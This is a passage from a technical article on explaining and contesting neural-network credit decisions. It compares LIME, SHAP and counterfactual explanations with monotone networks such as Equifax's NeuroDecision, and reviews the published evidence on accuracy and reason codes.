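Anchors is a method for finding a few facts about a case that are enough to keep the model's decision the same for similar cases. The explanations in the last two rows count as evidence only if they conflict with a correct belief about lending, such as the belief that higher utilisation never makes a borrower safer.

Suppose LIME reports that the refused applicant's estimated risk would fall from 35% to 34% if utilisation rose by ten percentage points. If higher utilisation never lowers the true risk, the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. But the true risk might be 34% at both levels of utilisation. The model would then be off by one point for this applicant, and the refusal would still be correct because the cut-off is 15%.

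Even this modest inference requires an accurate surrogate. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the inference holds for artificial records that stay near the applicant and vary each input independently, if the surrogate's mean squared error is smaller than the variance that the suspicious input contributes to the surrogate's predictions. If utilisation typically varies by ten percentage points among those records, the surrogate's typical error must be below one point. In the diabetes test by Shrestha and colleagues, LIME's typical error at its default width was 24 points.

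A counterfactual has a similar weakness. If a nearly identical applicant would have been approved, one of the two decisions may be wrong, but the error could be in the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss only a counterfactual version of SHAP, in a footnote. They consider this version inadequate because it relies heavily on predictions for records far from the applicant, and so cannot reliably reveal even a nearby inaccuracy.

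The applicant's belief may also be false. For instance, people with very high incomes sometimes have irregular earnings, so a model that treats them as riskier could be right.

Despite these results, explanations can still help someone who wants to complain. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes an earlier, more hopeful view that information about the key variables behind a decision is valuable to people who want to contest it. That view and these results can both be correct, because an applicant can use an explanation to find which record to check, and the corrected record can then show that the refusal was wrong.

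### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

The simplest such evidence is an incorrect input. Suppose the invented applicant's utilisation figure is a clerical error and the true figure is as good as the best value. Running the model once with the correct figure gives a risk of 11.9%, below the cut-off. The lender could reject this evidence only by doubting the model it used to refuse the loan. But this applicant's notice did not mention utilisation. A US applicant can get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and might find the error there, but the report does not show how correcting it would change the predicted risk.

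*Beyond Explanation* (2026) therefore proposes letting applicants test whether modified inputs change a decision, without access to the model's internal workings. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend a similar test limited to a few relevant inputs, but acknowledge that it could expose proprietary information. A lender could reduce that risk by testing only corrections that the applicant can document.

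Disagreement among equally good models can also support a challenge. Suppose a lender trains 100 networks that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and that perform equally well. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 of the networks are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A network picked at random from the set is therefore wrong about this applicant with a probability of at least

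$$\min(0.7,\ 0.3) = 0.3$$

SHAP explains one network at a time, so it cannot show whether the other 99 would make the same decision. Training them would be expensive for some lenders, though many could do it once and reuse the set for all applicants. Agreement among the networks would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because all 100 could refuse an applicant after learning the same mistake from the same data.

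Finally, the applicant may have relevant information that the model never considers, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender has no formula for weighing it, so someone has to judge how much it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports access to all three kinds of evidence, since it lets people express their point of view and calls for measures to correct inaccurate data. This is a broad reading, and part of it rests on a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but is not itself binding.

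### Honest reasons or grounds for a challenge

The opposing view is that this demands too much of an explanation. A notice of refusal is only meant to give the principal reasons honestly. Regulation B does not require the lender to prove that the refusal was correct or to explain how each factor worked. The Court of Justice likewise rejected disclosure of the algorithm as a substitute for an intelligible explanation. Seeing the 24,577 parameters in Tejero's network would not help an applicant understand a refusal.

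This is largely right as an account of the US duty, and evidence from credit data gives it some support. In tests by Blattner and Spiess, the versions of SHAP that picked the largest positive attributions identified reasons much better than random selection did. A list of such reasons cannot show whether the lender was right to refuse, but it would be a mistake to reject it on that ground.

But an honest notice may be of little use. Every reason given to the invented applicant is true, yet none gives the applicant cause to check the one figure that was wrong. In the EU, where an explanation must also help people challenge a decision, the ranking would not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an older argument by Edwards and Veale that attributions can be correct and still explain nothing useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision or have a mistake corrected.

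The lender could deal with much of this by printing the recorded value of every input beside the reasons and offering to rerun the model if the applicant documents a mistake. The applicant would then see the wrong utilisation figure without needing to understand SHAP.

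## Constraining the network so that its reasons can be read directly

SHAP, LIME and sensitivity analysis are applied to a network that has already been trained. A lender can instead constrain the network during training, so that raising a given input can only raise the estimated risk, or can only lower it. If higher utilisation can only raise the estimated risk, an applicant whose notice gives "utilisation" as a reason would never have to borrow more to improve their score. Equifax sells such a network, called NeuroDecision, and its staff wrote much of the published case for using one in lending.

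### One direction for each input

Let $f$ be the network's log-odds of default. Raising input $i$ never lowers $f$ if

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ in the domain}$$

The domain contains every permitted combination of input values, whether or not any borrower has it. "Almost every" excludes the points where a ReLU unit switches on, because the slope has no single value there. For inputs that should lower risk, such as the age of the oldest account, the inequality is reversed.

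As the first section explained, the slope for an input in a network with one hidden layer is found by multiplying the weights along each path from that input through a unit that is on, then adding the products. In the toy network, utilisation has two paths, with products of −0.2 and +0.5, and the condition fails wherever only the first path's unit is on.

The simplest way to guarantee the required direction of effect is to make the product of the weights along every path from a constrained input to the output non-negative. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (Alif and Afrin, 2026) does this by replacing the relevant weights with their absolute values, so training cannot produce a wrong sign. Inputs without a required direction keep unconstrained weights in the first layer.

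This requirement is stricter than necessary. If the toy network's second unit were $\max(0,\,u+q+1)$, it would be on for every applicant, and the slope for utilisation would be 0.3 everywhere despite the negative path. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a trained monotone network in which 42,972 of the 100,000 paths were negative.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that non-negative weights also limit a network to convex functions when all its hidden units are ReLUs. In a convex function, each further step in an input raises the log-odds at least as much as the step before, so the network could not learn that a first missed payment matters more than a fifth. They propose alternating ReLU layers with layers of mirrored ReLUs, $-\max(0,-s)$, which rise up to a threshold and then stay flat.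 They prove that three such hidden layers are enough to fit any rising pattern on any finite set of points.

### Penalties and proofs

A lender can also leave the weights free and penalise wrong slopes during training, by minimising

$$\text{prediction error} \;+\; \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,-\partial f/\partial x_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

A slope of −0.2 at a record adds $0.04\lambda$ to the penalty, and a slope of +0.3 adds nothing. But the software evaluates the penalty only at a sample of records, so the slope can still have the wrong sign between them.

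Liu and colleagues therefore try to prove that the trained network is monotone by searching for the smallest slope anywhere in the domain. Since each ReLU unit is either on or off, this is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. For the toy network, the search would return −0.2 and a counterexample such as 10% utilisation with no inquiries. If the smallest slope is negative, they increase $\lambda$ tenfold and train again. With 100 hidden units, the search took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer, but an exact search becomes impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, they train each pair of layers to be monotone and check the pairs separately.

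A proof can reveal faults that individual (ICE) curves miss. Liu and colleagues give the example of a network for predicting reoffending that passed the usual check for one defendant, because the predicted risk moved in the right direction when each of the four constrained inputs changed on its own. But lowering several of those inputs together raised the predicted risk.

Alif and Afrin had less success certifying penalised networks. Their six tasks used federated learning, in which several data owners train one model without pooling their records. One task was German Credit, where a longer or larger loan should never improve the predicted rating.

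| Training on German Credit | Permitted inputs with a wrong slope | Test applicants with a wrong slope |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Penalty at real records | 1.3% | 0.35% |
| Penalty at real and random records | 0.3% | 0.10% |
| The same, plus known counterexamples | 0.0% | 0.05% |
| Monotone by construction | 0 | 0 |

Unconstrained training on pooled data gave almost the same result (7.7% of permitted inputs), so the federated setting was not the cause. Across the six tasks, the exact check did not certify any penalised network on any rule. Even with the method in the fourth row, a search found real violations of 63% of the rules, and the check was inconclusive on the rest. The check was limited to 30 seconds per rule, so a longer one might certify some networks. But for a lender that wants to promise every applicant the direction in which an input will move their score,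 building the constraint into the weights looks safer.

Alif and Afrin also warn against testing monotonicity by comparing random pairs of people and counting how often the one with the higher input gets the wrong ranking. The two people also differ in every other input, so a wrong ranking doesn't show that the network isn't monotone. On census income data, a monotone network "failed" for 29% of pairs, exactly as often as an unconstrained one.

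### Reasons from the scoring model itself

Points below maximum is hard to use in an unconstrained network because, as the toy network showed, an input's best value can depend on the other inputs. The Equifax patent by Turner and McBurnett (2021), *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, treats finding it for every consumer as impractical. In a monotone network, it is always one end of the input's range. If $f$ is now the score, $x_i$ the consumer's value and $x_i^*$ the best value, the patent defines the points lost on input $i$ as

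$$f(x_1^*,\dots,x_i^*,\dots,x_n^*) - f(x_1^*,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n^*)$$

With 30 inputs, this method takes 31 model runs, and the run on the best record can be reused for every applicant. It needs no surrogate model or background sample.

The patent's method reaches monotonicity by trial and error. The developer transforms or drops inputs until each one has a steadily rising or falling relationship with default in the data, trains the network, and computes its slopes for a sample of consumers. If a slope has the wrong sign, the developer drops an input or changes the number of hidden units or layers, and tries again. The process can always end, because a network with a single hidden unit is monotone in every input. But such a network ranks applicants by one weighted sum, much as a scorecard does. Checking a sample of consumers also does not prove that the slopes have the right sign for everyone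 else.

A small change makes the toy network monotone:

$$z = -3 + 0.1\max(0,\,u) + 0.2\max(0,\,u+q-3)$$

The applicant with 80% utilisation and three inquiries still has $z = -0.6$, and the best record, with no utilisation and no inquiries, has $z = -3$. There are at least three ways to measure how much each input raised this applicant's $z$.

| Input | Points below maximum | SHAP, compared with the best record | Fall in $z$ if only this input had its best value |
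|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Inquiries | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

None of these figures has the wrong sign, but points below maximum assigns inquiries zero because three inquiries do no harm to somebody with no utilisation. If late payments separately added 0.4, they would rank above inquiries in the first two columns and below them in the third. Taking reasons directly from the scoring model avoids approximation error, but a lender still has to choose what values to give the other inputs while it measures one of them.

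### Equifax's four tests

McBurnett and colleagues compared NeuroDecision with alternatives on three sets of loan records.

| Method of explanation | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic surrogate | Monotone network and logistic regression, both with 30 inputs | Different or reordered reasons for 95% of consumers |
| Points below maximum | Monotone and unconstrained networks, both with 56 inputs | 99.79% of reasons differed in content or order |
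| SHAP, compared with the best record | The same two networks | Only negative attributions in the monotone example, only positive ones in the unconstrained example |
| SHAP, compared with the best record | Monotone network with 30 inputs and XGBoost with 80 | Some consumers scored above XGBoost's supposed best record |

The surrogate, a logistic regression, reproduced both the network's scores and its reasons poorly. For consumers the network scored at 400, the surrogate's scores ranged from 348 to 563, and for those the network scored at 720, they ranged from 629 to 816. Two of the surrogate's inputs were statistically insignificant and a third had the wrong sign. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of collections, while the surrogate's was bankcard utilisation, which was not among the network's top four reasons.

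Still, the 95% figure exaggerates the problem, because it counts any change in order as a mismatch and some of the mismatched reasons are near-synonyms. In the example described as the most egregious, the two lists share no entries, but the network's main reason is "30 Days Delinquency Occurrences" and the surrogate's list includes the number of accounts 30 days late. The surrogate regression also seems to have learned from defaults rather than from the network's scores. Training it on those scores might have made it match the network more closely.

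The 99.79% figure is even weaker evidence of errors. Two models that work differently should often have different reasons, and the comparison cannot show which reasons are right. The individual curves described earlier, in which larger arrears improved the unconstrained network's score, are much stronger evidence against that network.

In the SHAP tests, the reference was a record meant to have the best value of every input. In the example for the monotone network, every attribution lowered the score, as the mathematics guarantees. In the unconstrained network, every attribution for one consumer raised the score, so this consumer scored higher than the "best" record. The largest attribution was for the share of an instalment loan still outstanding, which was 0.98 for the consumer and 0.13 for the reference. McBurnett and colleagues conclude that paying off the loan would lower the score.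 However, the attribution shows only that 0.98 gave a higher score than 0.13 on average across the orders in which inputs can be switched from the reference's values to the consumer's. The score could rise or fall between 0.98 and 0.13.

XGBoost and the monotone network predicted defaults on European personal loans about equally well, with Gini coefficients of 0.424 and 0.421 (AUCs of about 0.71). But in XGBoost, one consumer's largest favourable attribution came from a high ratio of loan payments to income. The paper doesn't report how common such cases were, and Equifax had an interest in finding them. It also tested only the unconstrained version of XGBoost, although the software has an option for monotone constraints. The last two tests therefore support constraining a model, but not choosing a network over trees. They also show SHAP giving sensible reasons once the model is monotone.

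### The price in accuracy

McBurnett and colleagues report that unconstrained networks fit the development data better but did worse on later loans in every comparison the team had made. Equifax's next published test offers little support for this finding. *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes a project on consumer loans from the Spanish bank Sabadell, supervised by the Bank of Spain. On later loans, the monotone network improved on logistic regression by 2.0%, about the same as the unconstrained network's 1.9%. XGBoost improved on logistic regression by 3.5% without constraints and by 2.6% with them, so the constraints removed about a quarter of its advantage.

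Researchers outside Equifax also find that monotone networks perform almost as well as unconstrained ones. Alif and Afrin compared five constrained or penalised methods with unconstrained training on six tasks. In 29 of the 30 comparisons, they established that the AUC changed by less than 0.01. The exception was the monotone network on German Credit, where 1,000 records were too few to establish this (the interval for the change ran from −0.014 to +0.012). For recurrent networks, which read a sequence of events, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports AUC changes between −0.0004 and +0.0023.

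The most systematic test on credit data used boosted trees. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models with three packages, with and without monotonicity constraints, on five public datasets. The last column gives the average relative loss.

| Dataset | Training records | Inputs constrained | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
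| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

A loss of 1.1% would lower an AUC from 0.780 to 0.771. AUC understates the loss in the bankruptcy models, because the squared error of their probabilities rose by about 13%, which would matter for setting capital. On LendingClub, Koklev trained on loans issued up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, where the constraints gave no advantage.

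These losses are for partial constraints, since Koklev left an input unconstrained whenever its direction was doubtful. The points-below-maximum method requires a known best value for every input, so a lender that uses it has to constrain the doubtful inputs too, or drop them. Equifax started with more than 1,000 candidate inputs for its car-loan model and kept 56.

### Inputs whose true effect changes direction

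Forcing an effect to run in one direction makes the model less accurate when the true effect changes direction. Suppose the U-shaped utilisation curve from earlier, $4(u-0.5)^2$, describes the true risk, and borrowers are spread evenly over the range. The rising curve with the smallest squared error is flat at 0.25 up to 75% utilisation and follows the true curve after that. It gives the same index to somebody who uses none of their limit and somebody who uses half, although their true indices are 1 and 0. It misses 63% of the variation in risk that utilisation explains. The applicant with no utilisation would also lose no points for utilisation, even though it is the source of their risk.

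A constraint on the direction of a feature's effect can be right on average but wrong for some applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records in which an older credit file counted for or against an applicant depending on utilisation. The standard scorecard measure, which compares defaulters with non-defaulters across the whole population, often missed this interaction. A network constrained to be monotone in file age could not represent it.

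The method in the Equifax patent sets the direction of each input's effect from that input's relationship with default, considered separately from the other inputs. This can give the wrong direction when inputs are correlated. Suppose the true risk index is the number of missed payments minus 0.1 for each open account, and people miss an average of 0.3 payments per account. Across the population, the index rises by 0.2 with each extra account, so the patent's rule would allow extra accounts only to worsen the score. But between two people with the same number of missed payments, the one with more accounts is safer. The constrained network could at best ignore the number of accounts.

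It makes sense to constrain only the inputs whose effect has a clear direction when the other inputs are held fixed. Alif and Afrin left age unconstrained when predicting income, because income does not rise steadily with age. Inputs left unconstrained need the same checks as those in any unconstrained network.

### What a fixed direction leaves open

Monotonicity does not determine how much of a prediction to attribute to each correlated input. The three debt-ratio networks described earlier are all monotone in every input and make identical predictions, but they get different SHAP attributions. Certifying that the networks are monotone would not help anyone choose between those attributions.

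Points below maximum has its own problem with linked inputs. If a network uses balance, limit and utilisation as separate inputs, the calculation for utilisation combines the applicant's 80% with the best possible balance, which may be zero. Nobody can have that record, so training did little to determine the size of the result, although the constraint still determines its sign.

The lender must also still choose a reference, because even a scorecard, which is monotone in every input, can rank its reasons differently when the reference changes. McBurnett and colleagues reject any explanation that uses other consumers' data. Their position would rule out the comparison groups in the official US commentary.

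### Additive models and Rudin's argument

An additive model avoids some of these difficulties by leaving out interactions between inputs. It sums a separate curve for each input, and in a neural additive model a small network computes each curve. Without interactions, the best value of an input is the same for everyone, even if the curve bends. With the U-shaped utilisation curve, the best value would be 50% for every applicant, so the points-below-maximum method works without monotonicity, although the lender must tell applicants which side of 50% they are on.

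With equal weight on the four combinations of 0% or 80% utilisation and no or three inquiries, the best additive fit to the monotone toy network assigns 2.1 to utilisation and 0.3 to inquiries. All three columns of the earlier table would show these same two numbers for the additive model, but its $z$ differs from the network's by 0.15 for each of the four combinations.

Separate curves can still produce unfair comparisons between related inputs. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) points out that a payment should count for more the later it is. If $f_{90}$ and $f_{60}$ are the curves for the numbers of payments 90 and 60 days late, this requires

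$$f_{90}'(x) \ge f_{60}'(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) enforces both this condition and ordinary monotonicity with penalties like the one above. Lenders can check the result much more easily than in a full network because they only have to examine one curve at a time. On a public credit dataset, *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) found no significant difference in accuracy between transparent networks and the alternatives.

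Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has made the best-known case for going further. As Koklev summarises her argument, explanations of black-box models can mislead, so high-stakes decisions should use models that people can interpret directly, which are often as accurate as black boxes. The tests of SHAP and LIME on credit data support the claim that explanations can mislead. Whether interpretable models are as accurate depends on the portfolio, as the comparisons in the first section showed for logistic regression.

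A monotone network only partly meets Rudin's standard. A reader can know whether increasing each input raises or lowers the score, but cannot work out the score from thousands of weights as they could from a scorecard. Koklev describes the constraints as one step along a range of interpretability. An additive model that predicts as well as a monotone network is the better choice for reason codes, because each input's effect on the score does not depend on the other inputs.

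### Searching for a change that reverses the refusal

A counterfactual explanation skips the division of blame and looks for the cheapest change that would get the applicant approved:

$$\min_{x'} \;\text{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le c$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is the changed record and $c$ is the cut-off. The cost might be the number of inputs changed or the effort involved. Inputs that the applicant cannot change stay fixed.

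Monotonicity makes this search much easier. The lender first runs the network with every changeable input at its best value. If the applicant is still refused, no change to those inputs would help. Reaching that conclusion for an unconstrained network could take an exponential number of runs. If the applicant is approved, the lender can find the threshold for one input by repeatedly halving its range. Suppose the monotone toy network's applicant, with 80% utilisation and three inquiries, faces a cut-off of 15%. In about seven runs, the lender can find that lowering utilisation to 42% would be enough for approval.

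The constraint also means that applicants can safely go further than the advice suggests. In the original toy network, with a cut-off of 4%, applicants without inquiries are approved only if their utilisation is between 9% and 44%. Such an applicant at 80% who learned that 44% was enough, and then paid off the whole balance, would be refused again.

There is usually more than one answer. In the monotone network, the applicant could also wait until the three inquiries drop off the file, and would then only need to reach 62%. Which option is easier depends on the applicant, so a lender that prints only one is guessing at their circumstances. Side effects can also undo the advice. If the applicant gets down to 42% by taking out a consolidation loan, applying for that loan adds a fourth inquiry, which puts the estimated risk at 17.7%, and the applicant is still refused.
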